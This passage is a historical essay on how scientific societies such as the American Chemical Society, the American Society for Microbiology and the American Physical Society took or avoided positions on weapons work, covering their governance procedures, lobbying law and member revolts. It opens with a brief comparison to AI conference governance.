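# How scientific societies have responded to dangerous uses of their fields

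## What can a scientific society do about dangerous uses of its field?

A scientific society is a membership organization for researchers or practitioners in one field. It usually publishes journals, holds meetings, charges dues, and lets its members elect at least some of the people who govern it. The American Physical Society, founded in 1899, is a typical large one. Its *Constitution and Bylaws* (2024) give its objective as "the advancement and diffusion of the knowledge of physics" and open membership to students, teachers, working physicists and interested outsiders.

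Since the First World War, when chemists developed poison gas for both sides, members have asked one scientific society after another to take a position on military work in its field. Later they also asked about hazardous research, meaning research whose conduct or results could cause serious harm by accident or misuse. Chemists faced these demands in the 1920s, and AI researchers were facing them in 2026. Some societies condemned the work, some defended it, and many declined to discuss it.

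### Types of body

National academies and licensing boards are easy to confuse with scientific societies. A national academy chooses its own members for their achievements and advises the government, often when asked. A licensing board is a public authority that decides who may practise a profession such as medicine, and it can take that right away. Physicists, mathematicians and AI researchers don't need a licence, so no board can end their careers by revoking one.

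A conference foundation is a non-profit that runs a research conference and answers to a board, not to voting members. The best-known example in AI is the foundation behind NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Cause IQ's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation*, a profile drawn from tax filings, lists no employees and revenue of $10.8 million in 2024. NeurIPS's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2026* (2026) lists fifteen officers and board members, eight of whom work for companies, including four for Google or Google DeepMind. Physicists who dislike their society's position can vote for a different vice-president, who becomes president two years later, but researchers who publish at NeurIPS have no such vote.

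Scientists whose society will not take a stand sometimes form a breakaway group. The atomic scientists' organisations that appeared in the United States and Britain after 1945 were similar, though their founders came from the bomb projects rather than from a dispute within a society. *A Code of Ethics on Arms R&D for Scientists and Engineers* (Paldy, 1998) quotes the British group's aims, which included making proposals for the international control of atomic energy. People joined because they shared those aims, so the leaders had no large dissenting faction to placate.

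An open letter is looser still, since it represents only the people who sign it. In 1987, as Paldy recounts, a campaign led by the biologist Jonathan King collected more than 1,000 signatures from scientists who pledged not to take part in biological weapons work. A society's president and half its council can sign such a letter without making it a stand, which is an official position of the society. Societies take care to keep the two separate. Under the American Physical Society's *Board and Council Joint Oversight Policies and Procedures* (2026), for example, members need approval from the society's president or chief executive before citing their affiliation with it in a public statement.

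### How a society reaches a position

Most stands come from a society's council, the governing body that can speak for it between votes of the members. The bylaws of the American Mathematical Society, for example, as quoted in its August *Minutes of the Council* (1991), required two-thirds of the entire Council to approve any statement on matters such as legislation or government policy, so an absence had the same effect as a vote against. The proposer had to give a month's written notice, and the Council had to wait another month between discussing the text and voting on it. The only shortcut was a unanimous vote with at least twelve members present.

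Some societies delegate their response to a committee. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, has a US Technology Policy Committee that publishes statements and advises government. The ACM calls the committee's work "entirely non-partisan and apolitical", though in 2020 the committee joined other experts in urging state governors not to use internet voting. A standing committee can respond quickly to a technical question, but it is poorly suited to questions that divide the society's members, because they have no say in the text.

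Members can also make their society take up the issue, if its rules let them. According to *Mathematicians Challenge Military Funding*, in Peace Magazine, a group that included current and past officers of the American Mathematical Society drafted two resolutions on the military's role in mathematics in early 1986. Two motions on military funding caused a heated debate at the society's meeting in January 1987, and the society then agreed to put five motions to a vote of all its members. Shulman's *Math Society to Vote on Military Funds* gave the membership as 20,000. About 7,000 voted, nearly twice the usual number. Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* reported that 57 per cent of them backed a refusal to support the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's "Star Wars" missile-defence programme. By two to one, voters also agreed that military funding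 might "skew and ultimately injure mathematics in the United States". Because most members did not vote, the Star Wars motion had the active support of only about a fifth of the membership.

The American Physical Society does not give its members such a vote on policy. Its procedure, in force since April 2026, shows how a modern society filters proposals. Suppose a member wants the society to oppose work on a new kind of nuclear warhead.

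1. The member submits a proposal to the Panel on Public Affairs, the committee in charge of policy statements. American Physical Society's *Generating APS Science Policy Positions* asks for at most 300 words, plus short notes on how the topic directly relates to physics and affects physicists. The panel can turn the proposal down.
2. If the panel goes ahead, it writes the draft. No other body may do so.
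3. The Council, which handles science and membership, comments on the draft. The Board, which manages the society, then votes on it. A second refusal by the Board ends the process.
4. All members have at least 30 days to comment.
5. The panel reads the comments and decides whether to keep the draft, revise it or drop it.
6. The Board votes again, this time on whether the panel has dealt with the comments. Two refusals at this stage are also fatal.
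7. The Council votes. If it approves, the statement is ready for publication.
8. If the Council refuses, the panel can revise and resubmit, or give up. A second refusal normally ends the matter.
9. The society publishes the statement and notifies the officers of its units, which are its specialist divisions, forums and regional sections.
10. After five years the Council votes either to renew the statement or to archive it.

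The process can take up to a year. Members can start it and comment on it, but they never vote on the text, and neither the Board nor the Council may edit what the panel writes. Anyone with a conflict of interest must stay out of the drafting and the voting, and the president has the final say on what counts as a conflict. This rule could matter a good deal on a weapons question, since some of the physicists who know most about warheads work for the laboratories that design them.

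When time is short, the Board can issue its own statement, but the statement expires after a year and the Board cannot renew it. A unit can also issue a statement on its own behalf if two-thirds of its executive committee agree, the Board approves, and the text makes clear that it may not represent the whole society.

In the physicists' society, one per cent of members can propose a change to the rules by petition, but the Board and Council decide whether to adopt it. In 1968 the members voted down an amendment that would have given them a vote on public questions. The American Anthropological Association's procedure, which also lets its sections issue statements, includes an appeal process, but the physicists' procedure does not. A system that allows a statement to be refused at so many stages will tend to produce positions that almost nobody in the leadership objects to, and positions on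 weapons work rarely meet that condition.

### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

Silence is the weakest response. It needs no decision, although a council can choose it deliberately. At its August 1991 meeting, the mathematicians' Council voted to table a resolution on closed universities in the West Bank and Gaza, and so took no position. A silent society compels nobody, and governments and companies remain free to recruit its members.

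A society can go a step further by hosting debates in its meetings and journals. The objection members most often raise to official stands, as Paldy summarises it, is that scientists may speak as individuals, but a society has no business claiming to speak for all its members when their opinions are sharply divided. Hosting a debate avoids this objection because the society takes no position, but it also leaves the society without a position to present to a government afterwards.

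A scientific society can publish a technical study, in which an expert panel assesses whether a weapon or technology would work without judging whether it is moral. At the American Physical Society, outside experts review these reports and the Council approves them before publication. Members who disagree about the ethics of a weapon may still agree about its physics. Congress and the Pentagon can ignore the findings.

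A society can pass a resolution saying what it thinks should happen. The American Physical Society's *APS Statements*, as listed in January 2017, covers subjects as different as the use of nuclear weapons, the nuclear test ban, the conservation of helium and perpetual motion machines. A resolution can also bind the people who act for the society. The mathematicians' Star Wars motion barred anyone representing the society from seeking money for the programme or putting researchers in touch with its funders, but it could not stop individual mathematicians from applying for Star Wars grants.

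A society needs an ethics code, its written rules of professional conduct, to govern how individual members behave. These codes often barely cover weapons. Amy Smithson, a specialist in weapons proliferation, complained that most professional bodies in science have codes but usually use them only to punish plagiarism and fraud (reported in Harris, 2014, *A question of responsibility*). Engineers' codes cover more, and the duties they impose can conflict. Under the code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, as Paldy quoted it in 1998, members were to protect public safety and speak out against abuses, but also to keep their employers' technical processes confidential.

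Paldy himself proposed a single rule, that scientists should not take part in work that violates arms control agreements their countries have signed. He thought it would help those who wanted to refuse, because they would know that their colleagues approved. The rule is modest enough that many societies could probably accept it, but it does not restrict most weapons work, which is legal.

Publication rules have more force, because a society owns its journals and controls its meetings. It can reject a paper or require authors to discuss the risks of their results. However, authors can take a rejected paper elsewhere, and secret work never reaches a journal. Many scientists also dislike such restrictions on principle. A resolution text in committee minutes of the American Physical Society (2018) supports "unfettered communication" of everything that is not classified at the society's meetings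 and in its journals.

Finally, a society can censure a member, which is a formal public reprimand, or expel one. The American Physical Society can end a membership for non-payment of dues or for other reasons that its Board specifies. Its *Board of Directors Policies and Procedures* (2026) makes the Ethics Committee purely advisory, so the committee cannot impose penalties itself. An expelled physicist loses some standing among colleagues but can keep working on the same weapon in the same laboratory.

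### What US tax law allows

A society can also try to change the law. Many American societies are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and the IRS, the US tax authority, allows such charities to lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of what they do. Lobbying here covers only attempts to influence legislation, which does not include actions by executive agencies or courts. A society is therefore lobbying if it asks Congress to vote against a bill to fund a weapon, but not if it asks the Pentagon to abandon the weapon.

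By default the IRS judges what is "substantial" case by case, and it counts volunteers' time as well as money. A charity can instead elect a fixed spending limit. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives this limit as 20 per cent of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its exempt purposes, falling in stages to 5 per cent of spending above $1.5 million, with a ceiling of $1 million. At most a quarter of the permitted total may go on grass-roots lobbying, according to Political Law Briefing (2026). A body that spends $8 million a year, roughly the NeurIPS Foundation's expenses in 2024, could spend about $550,000 on lobbying, including some $137,000 on appeals to the public. A charity that exceeds the limit in one year pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and it can lose its exemption if it persistently exceeds the limit over four years. According to a Treasury decision carried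 by Tax Notes, unpaid lobbying that costs the charity nothing does not count towards this limit, which helps societies whose volunteers do most of their lobbying.

The detailed regulation, in the eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, gives societies still more freedom to speak. A message to a legislator is lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A message to the public counts as lobbying only if it also urges people to act. Nonpartisan analysis is exempt, and so is technical advice that a legislature requests in writing, which protects most technical studies. In one of the regulation's examples, an organisation writes a safety code for electrical wiring, and several states then turn it into law. Writing and publishing the code is not lobbying, because its main purpose was public safety, but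 pressing state legislators to adopt it is. Researchers who wanted to write safety standards for a new technology could rely on the same distinction. US tax law is therefore seldom a good reason for a society to stay silent about a weapon, though the society may have others.

### Judging what a stand achieved

Cases from different fields and decades can be compared by who decided, how the members reacted, and what changed afterwards. The last of these needs to be divided further, because saying that a society's stand "worked" can mean that the society adopted a position, that its members complied with it, or that the government or other sponsor of the work changed course.

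The mathematicians' referendum shows how much these outcomes can differ. The motions passed in January 1988. More than three years later, in March 1991, three Council members asked for a report on whether the society had carried out its own policy, according to the American Mathematical Society's *Minutes of the Council* (1991). The executive director and the former president, William Browder, answered that summer that no officer or staff member had sought Star Wars money. The society was reporting on itself, but the instruction was easy to follow because it only required officers and staff not to seek the money. The second motion asked the society's representatives to work for a larger share of non-military funding. Browder wrote that a substantial number of members had taken personal offence at it and resigned, and that relations with the Pentagon officials who funded mathematics had turned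 noticeably cold.

Browder could point to the society's efforts on funding but not to results. The society had lobbied for a bigger budget for the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder, but separate agencies and congressional committees set the military and civilian budgets. A 1990 budget agreement then barred Congress for several years from moving defence savings into civilian programmes. The Gulf crisis that year stalled a wider campaign by scientific societies for a "peace dividend". The vote had little influence on the military share of mathematics funding after 1988 compared with several other factors.

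The same difficulty affects nearly every claim that a society changed a government's mind. Officials have many reasons for cancelling a programme, such as cost or a change of enemy, and they seldom record which one was decisive. Societies also tend to act when opinion is already moving. G.D. Mostow, the mathematicians' president at the time, said the vote reflected "widespread skepticism" about whether Star Wars could work. If the programme later shrank, that scepticism could explain both the vote and the shrinking. A society can also appear to have succeeded because all its members refuse the work, when the sponsor may simply give the task to another profession and still get the weapon built. A programme that ends soon after a society objects is therefore weak evidence of the society's influence. Documents or testimony from the sponsor's side are better evidence if they show that officials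 knew of the society's position and acted differently because of it.

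## Why have some societies defended weapons work?

Some scientific societies have used their influence to protect weapons programmes. In the 1920s the American Chemical Society lobbied against a treaty that banned poison gas, and from 1955 to 1968 the microbiologists' society ran an advisory committee for the US Army's germ-weapons laboratory. Both programmes employed or funded many of the societies' members. Many of the societies' leaders also believed in the work and would probably have defended it without the money.

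### The chemists and the Geneva Protocol

During the First World War the US Army created a Chemical Warfare Service to develop and produce poison gas. *Scientists and War* (Crowley, 2004) reports a talk in which the historian Daniel Kevles said the effort involved some 700 chemists and more than 20 academic institutions. At least 500 members of the American Chemical Society served in it. When the war ended, the service risked being abolished, and few senior officers supported it. General Amos Fries, its chief from 1920, found support in Congress, the chemical industry and the society.

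In June 1925 a conference in Geneva agreed on a protocol banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) points out that the text did not cover manufacture, stockpiling or verification, so a country could ratify it and still make gas in case an enemy used gas first. American ratification looked likely, because the US delegation had helped draft the protocol and the Senate had approved a similar ban in 1922 by 72 votes to 0. That earlier treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it.

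That August, more than a thousand members of the society met in Los Angeles and adopted resolutions against the protocol. The society then lobbied every senator. Edgar Fahs Smith, a chemist who had chaired the subcommittee on chemical weapons at the conference that produced the 1922 treaty, visited President Coolidge to argue against ratification. In November 1926 the Secretary of State, Frank Kellogg, met the society's representatives but failed to find a compromise.

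The chemists' best-known argument was that gas was humane. British army figures suggested that only about 3 per cent of gas casualties died, a much lower share than for other weapons. Historians now dispute those figures, and in the 1920s doctors knew little about the lasting effects of gas. But many veterans, having seen what artillery did, agreed with the chemists.

The society also feared for defence research. The protocol did not prohibit it, but Congress might well refuse to fund preparations to use a weapon the country had promised not to use. The Chemical Warfare Service was already small, with a budget averaging about $1.2 million a year in the late 1920s and early 1930s.

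Another argument was deterrence. The protocol had no means of enforcement, and Kellogg admitted that the United States would have to rely on the "good faith of nations". If another country cheated, Americans would need masks, gas of their own and chemists who understood both. Fries went further and told Congress that deadlier weapons would end war sooner.

Kevles, as Crowley quotes him, found that the chemists "displayed no moral anguish about their wartime role". The war had brought their profession public recognition, and a treaty that treated gas as uniquely wicked implied that they had earned that recognition through shameful work.

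The Senate debated the protocol for three days in December 1926. Joseph Ransdell of Louisiana took up the society's case and said he hoped the protocol would be buried too deep to return. The State Department could not find the necessary two-thirds majority and withdrew the protocol without a vote.

The society probably helped to defeat the protocol, but it is hard to believe that it could have done so alone. The chemists had some advantages that had little to do with their arguments. Opponents of the protocol had almost eighteen months to organise, compared with seven weeks for opponents of the 1922 treaty. The White House failed to enlist the War Department and the Navy, so senators got much of their technical advice from the Chemical Warfare Service and its friends. Because treaties need two-thirds of the Senate, the opponents had to win over only a little more than a third. The chemists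 also had allies with more votes than they had. The online history *U.S. Ratification Failure* lists the chemical industry and several veterans' groups, including the American Legion, which officially opposed ratification.

Later events gave some support to both sides. In the Second World War, President Roosevelt promised that the United States would use gas only if an enemy used it first. The country kept a large stock of gas but never used it in battle, which believers in deterrence could see as vindication. But the society had feared that ratifying the protocol would stop the Army from preparing for gas warfare, and Roosevelt's promise, which was close to what the protocol would have required, did not stop those preparations.

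The American Chemical Society changed its position in September 1970, when its board and council voted to support ratifying the Geneva Protocol. President Nixon had already asked the Senate to ratify it, so the chemists were following the government. His request came with a statement, which Time called the "one hitch", from Secretary of State William Rogers that the ban did not cover tear gas or herbicides. American forces were using both in Vietnam, and the Senate delayed again. In a letter written the day after a Senate hearing in December 1974, the American Chemical Society (1974) praised the Ford administration's revised policy as "most reasonable". President Ford signed the ratification in January 1975. The United States could still keep its chemical arsenal, so the chemists' new position did the weapons programme little harm.

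### The microbiologists and Fort Detrick

The American Society for Microbiology, called the Society of American Bacteriologists until 1961, had much closer ties to a single laboratory. The Army developed biological weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland from 1943, and it recruited many of the scientists from the society. In *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War*, Vogel (2021) used the society's archives to show how its leaders kept the subject off the agenda for twenty years.

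In 1947 members led by the geneticist Salvador Luria drafted a resolution warning that biological warfare would be even harder to control than atomic warfare. The society's president sent it to a committee of five, two of whom had done wartime research for Detrick, and it never came out of committee. A few months later an international congress of microbiologists in Copenhagen, which the American leaders did not control, condemned biological warfare by acclamation.

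Another member suggested a resolution against these weapons in 1952. Henry Scherp, the society's secretary-treasurer, answered that passing it would be hypocritical, because many respected members had worked on the weapons, some eagerly, and the society gave Detrick exhibition space and places on the programme at its annual meetings. Scherp had a point, since condemning a weapon also condemns the colleagues who built it. The member backed down and wrote that he was "not anxious to become a martyr". In the McCarthy years, a scientist who criticised military research could lose a grant or face an FBI investigation.

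The society set up its advisory committee in 1955, and the timing shows how much it mattered who was president. Ira Baldwin, Detrick's wartime scientific director, had discussed the idea in 1953 with Gail Dack, another Detrick veteran who was then the society's president. The general in charge of the Army's Chemical Corps (formerly the Chemical Warfare Service) supported it in 1954. But the president that year, C. B. van Niel, had no connection with the weapons programme, and Baldwin let the matter wait. The next president, H. Orin Halvorson, already sat on a Chemical Corps advisory council, and he created the committee.

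Halvorson's case was not unusual. By Vogel's count, half of the society's presidents between 1930 and 1970 had some connection with biological weapons research. Some of these links were slight, such as a wartime contract or an exchange of bacterial cultures, but others were substantial. Riley Housewright, for example, was Detrick's scientific director while he was president of the society in 1966.

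The committee's members needed security clearances, so the society's president could appoint them without being allowed to know about their work. Each member spent two or three hours with Detrick researchers in his own specialty, and the committee then gave the scientific director its criticisms. It was modelled on a committee that the American Chemical Society ran for the Army's chemists. Microbiologists envied the chemists' standing. The civil service paid bacteriologists less than biochemists of the same grade, and the society's leaders lobbied through a sister organisation to raise bacteriologists' pay. Detrick employed many of the bacteriologists who stood to gain. Professors also sent students to work at the laboratory, and their contacts later helped some of those students find university jobs.

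The committee's supporters had better reasons than pay for defending it. Secrecy cut Detrick's scientists off from their colleagues, and visits from outside experts gave them a form of peer review. The laboratory also did a lot of unclassified research. Its staff counted 1,375 published papers by late 1968, and civilian laboratories later adopted many of its methods for protecting workers from infection. Some supporters sincerely thought the country was neglecting a serious threat. Walter Nungester, the society's president in 1951, made that argument as insistently in private letters to friends as to the Pentagon.

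### The 1966 petition

Scientists who wanted to oppose these weapons found it quicker to go around their societies. In September 1966 two Harvard biologists, Edsall and Meselson (1966), asked colleagues across the country to sign a letter to President Johnson and collect more signatures. By December they had more than 5,000, according to *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers* (Kramer, 1966). The letter asked Johnson to stop using chemical weapons in Vietnam and to declare that the United States would not be the first to use chemical or biological weapons. Its signatories included 129 members of the National Academy of Sciences. The organisers had some institutional help. Meselson (1966) mentioned in a letter that the council of one membership body had agreed to endorse and distribute the appeal.

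Nobody from Detrick could stall an open letter in a committee, but President Johnson could disregard it. On 14 February 1967, his science adviser told him about accepting the letter on his behalf (Hornig, 1967, *Scientists' Petition on Chemical and Biological Weapons*). The high-level policy review that the signatories wanted did not begin until 1969, under Johnson's successor.

The petition had a more immediate effect on the microbiologists. It helped interest journalists in chemical and biological weapons, and in January 1967 the magazine *Science* reported that the American Society for Microbiology had a committee advising Fort Detrick. The society had always listed the committee in its official documents, but many members had never heard of it.

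### How the members ended the committee

At the American Society for Microbiology's annual meeting in New York in May 1967, a group of members forced a vote on dissolving the committee. They lost by roughly 300 to 30, according to a Detrick supporter's later recollection. Members in the Northern California Branch were more cautious. At a debate in November, they avoided judging the morality of biological weapons and asked whether an open scientific society with some foreign members should run a committee that required security clearances. They decided to ask the national society to disband it. The branch then put a resolution to all its members in a secret postal ballot, which closed on 19 January 1968.

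The committee had already recommended its own dissolution, in a unanimous vote at Detrick later that November, without condemning biological weapons. Its new chairman, James Moulder, had come to think after attending the California debate that no government agency should have a standing committee of the society. Some members agreed with him. Others still supported the laboratory but thought that two days of meetings a year had become too little to be useful.

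Luria, who had drafted the failed resolution of 1947, was now president. In May 1968 the society's leadership accepted the committee's recommendation, and he announced the decision at the annual meeting as an ethical stand against secret military research. Nobody applauded, and Merrill Snyder, from the Maryland branch, protested that he had been promised morality would play no part in the decision. Another member reminded the meeting that "many here had had their careers furthered by Fort Detrick". Members voted 172 to 58 to recommend that the society bring the committee back.

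Luria then apologised for presenting his own opinion as the society's, stopped talking about ethics and polled the wider Council by post. That summer the Council confirmed that the committee was finished, as he had announced in May. He could get this result only by dropping the ethical argument he cared about, because the majority was willing to end an awkward arrangement as long as nobody described this as a judgment on colleagues at Detrick.

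The chemists' equivalent committee had no such trouble. Sanford Elberg, who had chaired the microbiologists' committee, later said with some bitterness that the chemists "simply rode it through".

### Did any of this influence Nixon?

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Vogel discusses declassified papers from the preceding review, which give a fairly good view of the officials' reasons. The officials, led by Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, concluded that biological weapons had little military use and that the nuclear arsenal could deter a biological attack. They also warned that if the weapons did prove capable of mass destruction, smaller countries could acquire them cheaply. Army leaders joined the discussion late and offered to give up the biological programme in the hope of keeping their chemical weapons.

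These reasons were mostly strategic and would have applied whatever the microbiologists had decided about their committee. But public pressure helps explain why the review took place. Protest was growing on campuses and at scientific meetings, and a forthcoming United Nations report could embarrass the government. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, records press support for questions Congressman Richard McCarthy was raising, including why the Army's precautions had failed when sheep died in Utah in March 1968. The society's quarrel was a small part of this pressure. It deprived Detrick of a respectable ally at a bad moment, but the 1968 vote is not among the reasons Vogel reports from the review.

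Matthew Meselson, the petition's co-organiser, has a stronger claim to have influenced the decision. He served on the panel of scientific advisers that Kissinger commissioned, and the panel supported renunciation. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* says his friendship with Kissinger played "a significant role", although it relies partly on Meselson's own account. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, the introduction to an interview with him, goes further and says he was the reason Nixon also ended military research on toxins a few months later. Even if that overstates his influence, Meselson had access to the people making the decision without needing a society's vote.

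Nixon's decision opened the way to the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and stockpiling of these weapons as well. It took effect on 26 March 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The American Society for Microbiology adapted quickly. In early 1970 its Council passed, with little argument, a resolution praising the decision. By March the society was lobbying the Pentagon over the treatment of Detrick staff who were losing their jobs, many of whom were its members. In 1972 much of the laboratory became a cancer research centre, but by then much of the staff had left.

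## What happens when members demand a stand and leaders want neutrality?

While the microbiologists argued about one advisory committee, some American physicists asked for a rule that would let members of the American Physical Society make it vote on any public question. Members rejected that proposal in 1968 and a vaguer one a few years later. Even so, by 1974 the society was hosting debates on secrecy and military technology, paying physicists to work in Congress and giving a prize for public-interest work, and its president was sending advice to senators.

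### A rejected letter and a petition

In 1967 Charles Schwartz, a nuclear theorist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a letter to the magazine Physics Today urging physicists to oppose the Vietnam War. According to *Physicists and public policy*, a 1974 history by Barry Casper, the editors refused to print it because it did not deal with "physics as physics" or "physicists as physicists". Casper had a side in these disputes. When he wrote the history, he chaired the Forum on Physics and Society, a unit of the American Physical Society that came out of them.

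Schwartz answered with a petition to amend the society's constitution, which 248 members signed. Under the amendment, if one per cent of the members backed a resolution on "any matter of concern to the society", the society would have to hold a postal vote on it. In *Should APS Discuss Public Issues?*, Schwartz argued that any resolution with enough signatures was by definition a matter of concern, so the Council could not reject it on those grounds. He thought one per cent was high enough to stop an extreme faction from coercing the majority and low enough to give a respectable minority a hearing.

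He openly wanted a vote on Vietnam. He conceded that physicists had no unique competence to judge the war, but thought they shared responsibility for it with everyone else, and that people would read their silence as consent.

Schwartz also complained that one physicist could talk to another about anything, but nobody could reach the whole membership without the approval of a few officers and editors. He called this censorship. The editors replied that a magazine with limited space has to choose what it prints, and that they had offered him 3,000 words, in which he could include the rejected letter. For three months they printed at least part of nearly every letter they received about the amendment. They stopped in April 1968 because, as they explained in *Discussing the APS amendment* in Physics Today, most writers were now repeating each other. The long public argument was about whether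 physicists should vote on issues like Vietnam, and it hardly touched the war itself.

The ballots went out in May with a statement from the Council listing reasons to vote no. Physics Today's *Niels Bohr Library at AIP Shows Faraday Memorabilia*, a news page from that month, reported that members had never before voted on an amendment proposed by other members.

In *Electioneering at the polls*, Schmidt, Montgomery and colleagues complained that the Council's opponents had no chance to reply. Nine physicists at the University of Pittsburgh, some of whom opposed the amendment, wanted the society to cancel the vote and hold it again in the autumn. The society's president, John Bardeen, and its executive secretary, W. W. Havens, explained that some Council members had thought the magazine had already informed everyone and a statement would prejudice the vote, but a majority thought elected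 representatives had a duty to study the question and tell members their conclusion. Printing the statement in the magazine would have delayed the vote into the summer, and a separate mailing would have cost more than $2,000. Bardeen and Havens admitted that saving the money was "perhaps unwise".

The amendment lost by about three to one. The Council's statement was unfair, but it probably did not decide the result, because it would have had to sway about a third of the people who voted no.

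### The case for neutrality

Casper collected four arguments that physicists had made for keeping the society out of public issues, and replied to each. Versions of these arguments have come up in most later disputes of this kind.

Many physicists said that they had no special competence in social questions, so their society should stick to physics. After the vote, the magazine's editor, R. Hobart Ellis, made this case in Physics Today's *What We Are Not Against*. He was happy for physicists to be politically active as citizens, but he objected to the "halo effect", by which someone who has solved a hard problem in physics persuades others, and himself, that he also sees further on unrelated matters. Others replied that many physicists do know more than other people about weapons, arms control and energy. This seems right, but it doesn't justify a stand on Vietnam, where Schwartz himself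 had claimed no expertise. The limits of physicists' competence are a reason for their society to choose its subjects carefully, but a poor reason for it to say nothing about warheads.

Others worried that politics would dilute or disrupt meetings and journals that worked well. The reformers answered that extra sessions would be a service to the members who wanted them. They had the better argument, at least about meetings. The society's debate on missile defence in April 1969 drew more than 2,000 people, and Casper reported that later sessions on physics and society were consistently among the most popular. But hosting a session is much less divisive than adopting a position. Joel Primack, a physicist who wanted the society to do more public-interest work, still warned that if it took a stand without a consensus, important groups of members might become angry and alienated. His essay appeared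 in Forum on Physics and Society's *The APS and Public Affairs* (1974), a newsletter in which four physicists argued over the society's role.

Members also feared that political controversy would endanger federal funding, which paid for most university research in physics, and the credibility of the physicists who advised officials. The reformers replied that physicists' relationship with the government needed re-examining anyway. They said physicists had never debated as a community how much of their research the military should fund, and a small, self-perpetuating group had presented itself to the government as the voice of science. The reformers did not deny that a stand might endanger funding and credibility, but their reply implied that the risk could be worth taking.

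Opponents also pointed out that other organisations already existed for scientists who wanted to do politics. The reformers answered that only the physicists' own society could make policy work respectable within physics, where colleagues regarded anyone who took it up full time as a dropout. In 1968 Jay Orear of Cornell chaired one of those other organisations, the Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists had founded after the war and which was free to campaign. He still supported the Schwartz amendment, and wanted the physicists' society to face questions such as whether the University of California should run weapons laboratories.

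### Does taking a stand cost credibility?

Neither side in 1968 had any data on credibility. The best evidence now comes from an experiment on a journal, *Nature*, which endorsed Joe Biden for president during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) used an online survey of 4,260 people to test how the endorsement affected readers' trust. Some participants, chosen at random, saw a summary of the endorsement editorial, a screenshot of its headline and its opening paragraph. Participants then answered questions about their trust in *Nature* and in scientists. They could also request *Nature* articles on how well vaccines worked, so the study measured behavior as well as stated trust.

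Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement reported much less trust in *Nature* than those who did not, and they requested substantially fewer of the articles. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly, but most of these increases were too small to distinguish from chance. There was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

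*Political Endorsements and Trust in Science during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Zhang, 2021) has a strong design. Random assignment makes it hard to attribute the difference to anything except the message, and Zhang had registered the plan publicly. The result looks like good support for the physicists who feared for their credibility.

A much larger survey seems to support their opponents. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* drew on responses from 71,922 people and found that in most countries, most people trust scientists. Most also agreed that scientists should engage more in society and policymaking. The researchers cautioned that distrust among even a small minority could affect how policymakers treat scientific evidence.

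These results don't really conflict. A person can want scientists to take part in policy debates and still resent a journal for backing the other party's candidate. The survey is also weaker evidence than its size suggests. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* describes it as cross-sectional, meaning that the researchers questioned people at one time and did not test how anyone reacts when scientists actually intervene. Someone who agrees that scientists should engage in policymaking may be imagining an epidemiologist briefing a health minister, and may have no view on whether a learned society should condemn a missile.

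Neither study involved a scientific society or a weapon. This matters most for Zhang's experiment, because people have already begun to generalise from it. A summary on the publisher's website is titled *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, although Zhang tested one endorsement by one journal. Endorsing a presidential candidate is about as partisan as a scientific institution can get. Most weapons are less closely tied to a party, and physicists can claim expertise about warheads but not about candidates.

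Participants in the experiment also saw the endorsement just before giving their opinions, whereas most of the public will never hear of a society's resolution. Primack thought in 1974 that neither the government nor the press would take much notice of such statements. If he was right, a resolution would do less damage to public trust than an endorsement, but also less good. The people whose trust matters most to a society may be a few hundred officials and legislators, and no experiment of this kind has included them.

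The finding is a good reason for societies not to endorse candidates, but I would not apply it much beyond elections. For weapons, the risk probably depends on how much the weapon has become a party issue. Criticising Reagan's Star Wars programme put a society in a situation closer to *Nature*'s than criticising nerve gas did.

### Scientists who organised elsewhere

In January 1969, months after losing the vote, Schwartz helped to found Scientists for Social and Political Action, which could speak without the society's permission. He and Martin Perl, of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, held the group's first meeting during the society's meeting in New York. About 300 physicists attended, and many joined. The founders believed that the leaders of American science had become part of the Washington establishment and could no longer criticise it.

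The group's first campaign was against the antiballistic missile system, the government's planned defense against incoming nuclear missiles. That April the society held its debate on the system in Washington, with speakers on both sides, and used the title to limit the discussion to "technical aspects". The new group used the same meeting to lead about 250 physicists on a march to the White House, where the president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, received a delegation. After a long briefing from two experienced lobbyists, physicists also visited the offices of more than sixty senators, including every undecided senator. They brought petitions from physics departments in the senators' home states.

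The group did not need a council's approval for any of this. Its arms controllers, environmentalists, liberals and radicals could work together because they had all joined to campaign, whereas the society included people who had joined for the journals and some who worked on weapons. But the group could not claim to speak for physicists as a profession, and it still relied on the society to bring its recruits and marchers together in one city.

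The society's refusal only partly explains why the group formed. The founders also had a wider quarrel with the scientific leadership, and the Federation of American Scientists had formed more than twenty years earlier without any such refusal. But after the amendment was defeated, members who wanted to oppose a weapon collectively could not do so through the society and had to do it under another name.

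Breakaway groups can also make it easier for a society to remain neutral, because its leaders can tell members who want a stand to join such a group instead. Primack took nearly this position in 1974, arguing that it was entirely appropriate for scientists to enter political debates through the Federation of American Scientists but inappropriate for their professional societies to do so. The society is also likely to face less pressure to change when its most determined critics put their energy into another organisation.

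### The March amendment

Some members kept trying to change the society from within. On 30 October 1971, Robert March of the University of Wisconsin submitted a petition with 276 signatures (March, Orear and colleagues, 1972, *The APS Amendment on Professional Responsibility*). He wanted to rewrite the society's statement of purpose, not let members force votes. Under his proposal, the society would advance physics to increase understanding of nature and improve the quality of life for all people. It would also have to "shun" activities "judged to contribute harmfully to the welfare of mankind".

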